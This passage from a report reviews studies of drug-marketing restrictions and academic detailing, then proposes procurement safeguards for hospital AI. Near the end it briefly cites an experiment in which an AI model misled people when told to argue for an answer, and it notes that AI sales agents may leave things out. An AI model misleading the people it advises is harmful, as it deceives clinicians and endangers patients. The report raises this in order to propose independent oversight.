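Prescribing changed clearly at only nine of the 19 centres, and the content of the rules seems to have mattered. Eleven centres limited gifts and representatives' access to the building, and set out how they would enforce the rules. Eight of those eleven showed a clear change, compared with one of the eight that lacked at least one of these features. If the content of the rules made no difference, chance would produce a split this uneven only about 2% of the time. But the centres had an average of about 112 doctors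 each in the study, and the researchers could have missed a real change at a small centre.

The study can't show which of the three features caused the change, because the successful centres mostly had all three. Ian Larkin, quoted by Rea (2017) in *Restricting Pharmaceutical Reps' Marketing Tactics Changes Physician Prescribing Behavior*, stressed gifts. He pointed out that no centre had barred representatives completely, and that the most common rule was a ban on meals and other small gifts. But if gift bans were that common, some of the eight centres with weaker policies probably had one too, and only one of those eight showed a change. A gift ban may therefore do little if nobody enforces it.

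Larkin also said that the study could not definitively prove cause and effect. The centres chose to adopt their rules, and a centre that wanted less commercial influence may have encouraged generic drugs in other ways at the same time. Because the results concern market share within drug classes, they show that doctors chose different drugs, but not whether doctors treated fewer people who didn't need a drug. The researchers did not measure patients' health.

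### Gift rules in medical schools and states

The rules doctors train under as students may affect what they prescribe years later. King, Essick and colleagues (2013), in *Medical school gift restriction policies and physician prescribing*, studied 14 US medical schools that had restricted gifts by 2004. They compared graduates who had studied under the restrictions with earlier graduates of the same schools, measuring how often each group chose a newly marketed psychiatric drug over older drugs in its class in 2008 and 2009. Graduates of 20 schools that adopted such rules only in 2008 served as controls.

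| Share of prescriptions in the class | Before the rules | Under the rules | Controls, same two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyvanse, a stimulant | 7.4% | 5.9% | 8.3% and 9.1% |
| Invega, an antipsychotic | 1.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% and 1.4% |

After adjusting for specialty and other factors, King and colleagues estimated that doctors who had trained under the rules had 56% lower odds of choosing Vyvanse and 75% lower odds of choosing Invega. The Vyvanse figure depends heavily on the adjustment, since the shares in the table give a fall of about 29%. The Invega figure is based on only 102 doctors who prescribed the drug. The rules had no clear effect on a third drug, the antidepressant Pristiq. Schools may also have taught students about marketing when they introduced the rules, and the study can't separate the effects of the teaching from those of the rules.

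Because state laws differ, researchers can compare gift rules with disclosure rules. King and Bearman (2017), in *Gifts and influence*, used 189 million prescriptions from 2005 to 2009 to track the same three drugs and the antidepressant Cymbalta during their first year on sale. For each drug, the table shows how much lower the odds of a doctor prescribing it in a given month were than in states with no rules.

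| State rules | Vyvanse | Cymbalta | Invega | Pristiq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most gifts banned and other payments public (Minnesota, Vermont) | 48% | 39% | 40% | 83% |
| Gifts limited (California, Nevada) | 34% | 37% | 31% | 29% |
| Companies report spending to the state (Maine, West Virginia, Washington, D.C.) | 25% | 6% (could be chance) | 18% | 25% |

King and Bearman conclude that banning or limiting gifts is likely to work better than disclosure alone. This comparison is limited evidence against Open Payments, because companies in the disclosure states reported total spending that the public could not easily see. Research on state laws also found that such confidential reporting had little effect on payments. The clearest evidence for gift rules comes from California and Nevada, which limited gifts without requiring disclosure.

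The researchers had almost no data from before the laws, so doctors in these states may already have been more cautious about new drugs. To test this, they looked at Colorado, whose legislature passed a disclosure law that the governor vetoed. Doctors there did not prescribe consistently less than doctors in other states without rules, though the estimates were lower for three of the four drugs. In Vermont, prescribing of Invega halved after the state extended its ban to all gifts. The size of the effects remains doubtful. Pristiq, for example, showed the largest effect of the gift bans but no clear effect of the medical school rules.

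A comparison of Massachusetts, which restricts industry payments to physicians, with New York, which doesn't, gives weak evidence in the same direction. *Industry payments and physicians prescriptions* (2021) found that a 1% rise in payments in New York was associated with 0.01% to 0.04% more medicine supplied. The association was slightly weaker in Massachusetts in two of the three statistical models and no different in the third.

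Gift rules are now common at leading medical schools, but strict limits on sales representatives' access are rare. Bhat, Shenoy and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in U.S. medical school conflict of interest policies*, graded the written policies of 30 top-ranked schools in 2023 against professional standards. Twenty-five schools fully met the standard for gifts, but only two fully met the standard for sales representatives on campus. Fourteen schools scored lower overall than in 2014, and eleven scored higher. Every school had at least one dean or head of clinical teaching who took industry payments.

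A written policy may also have little influence on staff who don't know it. *Doctors’ Conflict-of-Interest* reports that fewer than half of the clinical researchers interviewed at Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, could describe their institution's policy.

### Whether restrictions delay useful drugs

Doctors at a hospital that keeps representatives out may hear about new drugs later. *Physician Prescribing Changed Following Restrictions on Pharmaceutical Detailing* (Psychiatric News Alert, 2017) quotes an editorial on the Larkin study in which Colette DeJong and Adams Dudley warned that restricting visits carries risks if hospitals don't replace the education about new drugs that the visits offer.

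In a 2012 study, George Chressanthis and colleagues tried to measure the delay. They grouped tens of thousands of doctors by how freely sales representatives could see them. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that doctors with "very low" access took up to 4.6 times longer to start using sitagliptin, a new diabetes drug, than doctors with "medium" access. After the FDA put a black box warning on another diabetes drug, rosiglitazone, the "very low" group was up to four times slower to cut back on it than the "low" group.

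The rosiglitazone result is the more troubling of the two because it concerns a known danger. It is also believable, since the makers of competing drugs had a strong incentive to tell doctors about the warning. But doctors who avoid representatives may be slower to change their habits for other reasons, and the study did not follow the same doctors before and after a restriction. According to *Barriers and facilitators to the uptake of new medicines into clinical practice* (Medlinskiene, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2021), AstraZeneca funded the study and employed two of its authors. Another author, Pratap Khedkar of the consulting firm ZS Associates, told the trade magazine Pharm Exec that the researchers had no data on patients, that any harm to patients was speculation, and that restrictions could also have benefits.

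King and Bearman asked whether doctors could learn about new drugs from colleagues instead of sales representatives. They rated Vyvanse and Cymbalta as improvements on older drugs, because Vyvanse is harder to abuse and Cymbalta also treats some kinds of pain. They rated Invega and Pristiq as near copies of existing drugs. They counted two doctors as peers if both worked in the same area and specialty and had graduated from the same medical school in the same year.

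In states that banned gifts, the average doctor wrote an estimated 5.2 Cymbalta prescriptions a year without peer influence, and 10.2 if peers prescribed it heavily. In states without rules, the estimate was 9 without peer influence, and peers added less than one. For Vyvanse, peers raised the estimate in gift-ban states from 2.8 to 4.3, still below the 5 in states without rules. Peers made no meaningful difference for Invega or Pristiq. Doctors therefore seem to have told each other about the better drugs and ignored the others.

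This is only partly reassuring. About 8% of doctors had a peer by this definition, and so few prescribed Invega or Pristiq that the study could easily have missed an effect. Gift bans were also associated with slower uptake of all four drugs, including the two better ones. Restrictions probably delay some useful treatment, but researchers have not measured how much that harms patients. Delay can also protect them, as it would have with rofecoxib, whose dangers became known only after doctors had prescribed it widely.

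### Educators who copy the sales visit

Academic detailing is one way to supply the missing education. Educators with no product to sell visit clinicians and present independent evidence in the format of a sales visit. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai published an early randomised trial of the method in 1983. The trial compared visits from clinical pharmacists with written materials among 435 doctors. According to *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings*, the visits changed what doctors prescribed, and doctors who received more follow-up visits changed their prescribing more.

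The educator is usually a pharmacist, doctor or nurse. Visits typically last 15 minutes to an hour, much longer than most of the Neurontin visits. The educator asks how the clinician treats a condition, finds out what the clinician knows and doubts, and chooses evidence relevant to those doubts. Many educators also bring data on the clinician's own prescribing, and some return to see what has changed.

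In one Norwegian programme, educators spent 20 minutes with each of 212 general practitioners in two cities, encouraging them to replace the painkiller diclofenac with naproxen. Relative to the whole country, diclofenac prescribing fell by 1.4 per 1,000 inhabitants a month in one city and by 1.1 in the other.

Most funding for visits by independent educators comes from organisations that pay for medicines or provide care. The US Department of Veterans Affairs runs a large national programme, and insurers and employers have long funded efforts to inform doctors about generics, according to *Paying Physicians to Prescribe Generic Drugs and Follow-On Biologics*. These funders have no drug to sell, but they save money when doctors choose cheaper drugs. University experts usually write the educational material, which gives some protection against funders putting cost before patients.

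In *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (2025), Rome, Dancel and colleagues reviewed 118 studies published between 2007 and 2022 and focused on the 36 with the lowest risk of bias. Where they could calculate the change, the share of patients who received the targeted treatment moved in the intended direction by a median of 4.0 percentage points. The middle half of the results ranged from 0.3 to 11.3 points. An earlier review of older trials found a median of about five points.

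Of 67 prescribing outcomes in those 36 studies, 36 clearly improved. The success rate depended on the format.

| Type of programme | Outcomes that clearly improved |
|---|---|
| Visits to individual clinicians | 20 of 29 (69%) |
| Group visits, mixed formats or format not stated | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| Visits combined with other measures, such as data on the clinician's own prescribing | 26 of 38 (68%) |
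| Visits alone | 10 of 29 (34%) |

The other measures may therefore have contributed to the result. In a US trial aimed at heavily marketed sleeping pills, those pills' share of sleeping-pill prescriptions was about a quarter lower among doctors who received both a 45-minute group session and computer alerts than among doctors who received neither. The share was about as low among doctors who received only the alerts. Computer alerts, which Practice Fusion used for a sponsor's marketing, can evidently also counter marketing when they are honest.

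Eleven of the 36 studies found no clear improvement in any outcome. For example, visits did not reduce antipsychotic use in nursing homes in Ontario and Connecticut, or increase the use of blood thinners for atrial fibrillation in Massachusetts. The reviewers counted changes in prescribing, not in patients' health. They also had an interest in the result, since Avorn was one of them and others worked for Alosa Health, an organisation that provides academic detailing.

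### How US hospitals check AI now

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI already report testing it. In 2024, 71% of US hospitals used predictive AI within their health-record software, up from 66% in 2023, according to ASTP, the federal office for health technology. Of the hospitals that used it, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% monitored it after launch, according to the American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025). In 2023, only 61% of hospitals with predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local data, MedTech Dive reported.

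These are hospitals' own answers, and they don't show how thorough the checks were, whether hospitals tested products before buying them, or whether they ever rejected one because of the result. A hospital may use many models and test only some, so *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (2025) counted a hospital as testing for accuracy only if it had done so for most or all of its predictive AI. Surveys with other questions and samples give lower figures. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026) cites one in which 47.4% of hospitals made no accuracy assessment.

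Small hospitals are more cautious about predictive AI or less able to buy it. Healthcare Dive reports that half of critical access hospitals, which are small and remote, used it in 2024, compared with 80% of other hospitals.

Testing may also be falling behind as the products change. By 2025, more US hospitals used generative AI than predictive AI (*Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, 2026), and errors in written text are harder to count than missed cases of sepsis. In *Health systems invest billions in AI but clinical leaders aren’t sold* (Dyrda, 2026), senior doctors and nurses at large health systems said that investment in AI was outpacing strategic discipline.

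### Limits on access to the people who decide

A hospital could apply the rules of the stricter teaching hospitals to AI. Staff who choose, test or vote on a product would accept nothing of value from its seller. The seller would deal with one purchasing office and answer questions in writing. The hospital would bar sellers that broke these rules from bidding for a fixed period, because prescribing changed mostly at centres that had spelled out how they would enforce their rules.

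The rules would need to cover more than those for drugs do, including grants to the hospital itself, such as Epic's, and conversations with AI sales agents, which doctors can have on their phones without a sales visit. The hospital could require staff to use an account that saves every conversation. Its evaluators could then check what an agent had left out, without asking the seller for transcripts.

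Some sellers would still have easy access. A company that supplies a hospital's records software talks to its staff constantly and can add an AI feature to a product they already use. Doctors also adopt free tools themselves, so a purchasing rule would not have stopped Mount Sinai's doctors from using OpenEvidence. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians in the American Medical Association's 2026 survey used AI.

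Banning all contact with sellers could delay the adoption of good products, as it may with drugs. Even without such a ban, many hospitals were slow to replace the first version of Epic's sepsis model. A sensible rule would therefore let sellers send written notice of new versions, and contracts could require them to report known errors and the results of outside tests.

### A committee separate from the users

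Drug companies court heavy prescribers, and an AI seller also has reason to court the clinicians most enthusiastic about its product. A hospital could let those clinicians tell a committee why they want the product and how it performed in a trial, but leave the decision to members who neither requested it nor expect to use it. Members would declare any money they receive from sellers. The hospital could check some of these declarations against Open Payments, though the database doesn't cover payments to managers or from some AI companies.

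Separation has a drawback, because users know best whether an alert arrives at a useful moment. A committee that ignores them could buy an accurate product that nobody uses.

Many hospitals may not have a formal process to build on. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (2026) lists three types of arrangement for evaluating AI, identified through interviews at academic medical centres: "well-defined, emerging, and interpersonal". Each centre's resources shaped which type it had. If an evaluation depends on a few people who know each other, a seller needs to persuade only those people.

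### A local trial before purchase

A local trial replaces the seller's accuracy figure with the hospital's own. A basic version would have four steps:

1. Before seeing any results, the committee writes down the task, what counts as an error and the lowest acceptable accuracy.
2. The hospital runs the product on its own recent cases without showing the output to the staff treating those patients.
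3. Reviewers who have not heard the sales pitch check a random sample of the output.
4. The hospital buys the product for that task only if it passes, and repeats the test after major updates or before using it for anything else.

The tool in the earlier worked example is right 85% of the time but worth using only above 90%, so a modest sample would be enough to show that it falls short. If reviewers checked 400 results and found 340 correct, the hospital could be fairly confident that the true figure lay between about 81% and 88%, and would refuse the tool. At ten minutes per result, the checking would take about 67 hours. If the tool's accuracy were 89%, reviewers would have to check nearly 3,800 results to distinguish it from the required 90%.

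Many health systems could not easily run such a trial. A survey by CCM and the research firm KLAS found that 93% of health systems had deployed AI, but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it (Pennic, 2026, *CCM and KLAS Research Report*).

### Advice from people with nothing to sell

Academic detailing for AI would send an independent evaluator to the people who buy and use these products. The drug trials suggest that the evaluator should meet people individually and show them their own data. For a sepsis model, the evaluator could show the head of an emergency department how many false alarms the model raised last month, which patients it missed and what other hospitals found. The visits could continue after the purchase, when staff may start using a product for tasks nobody has tested. They could also persuade a wary department to use a tool that works.

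Insurers, governments or groups of hospitals could pay for this, perhaps through the shared testing centres that Bergman and colleagues propose. An insurer might prefer that hospitals buy less AI, so the evaluators would need control over their own conclusions. They would also need information that doesn't come from sellers. One source may be ECRI, a patient-safety organisation that opened its error-reporting network to reports of AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Error reports can warn hospitals about a type of failure, but calculating an error rate also requires a count of how often hospitals used the product.

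An AI agent could give this advice cheaply if it were instructed to inform rather than sell. Someone independent would have to write and audit its instructions, because in the quiz experiment the same model helped or misled people depending on which answer it was told to argue for.

The case for all four safeguards rests on drug research and on reasoning about how AI is sold. The hospital surveys don't compare the AI bought by hospitals with the safeguards to the AI bought by hospitals without them. A large hospital group could make that comparison by introducing the safeguards at its hospitals in random order, a design that Rome and colleagues suggest for programmes that are hard to test in an ordinary trial. Researchers could then measure how often staff used AI for tasks on which it had failed a local test or never had one, and how much later the hospitals with safeguards adopted products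 that turned out to work.
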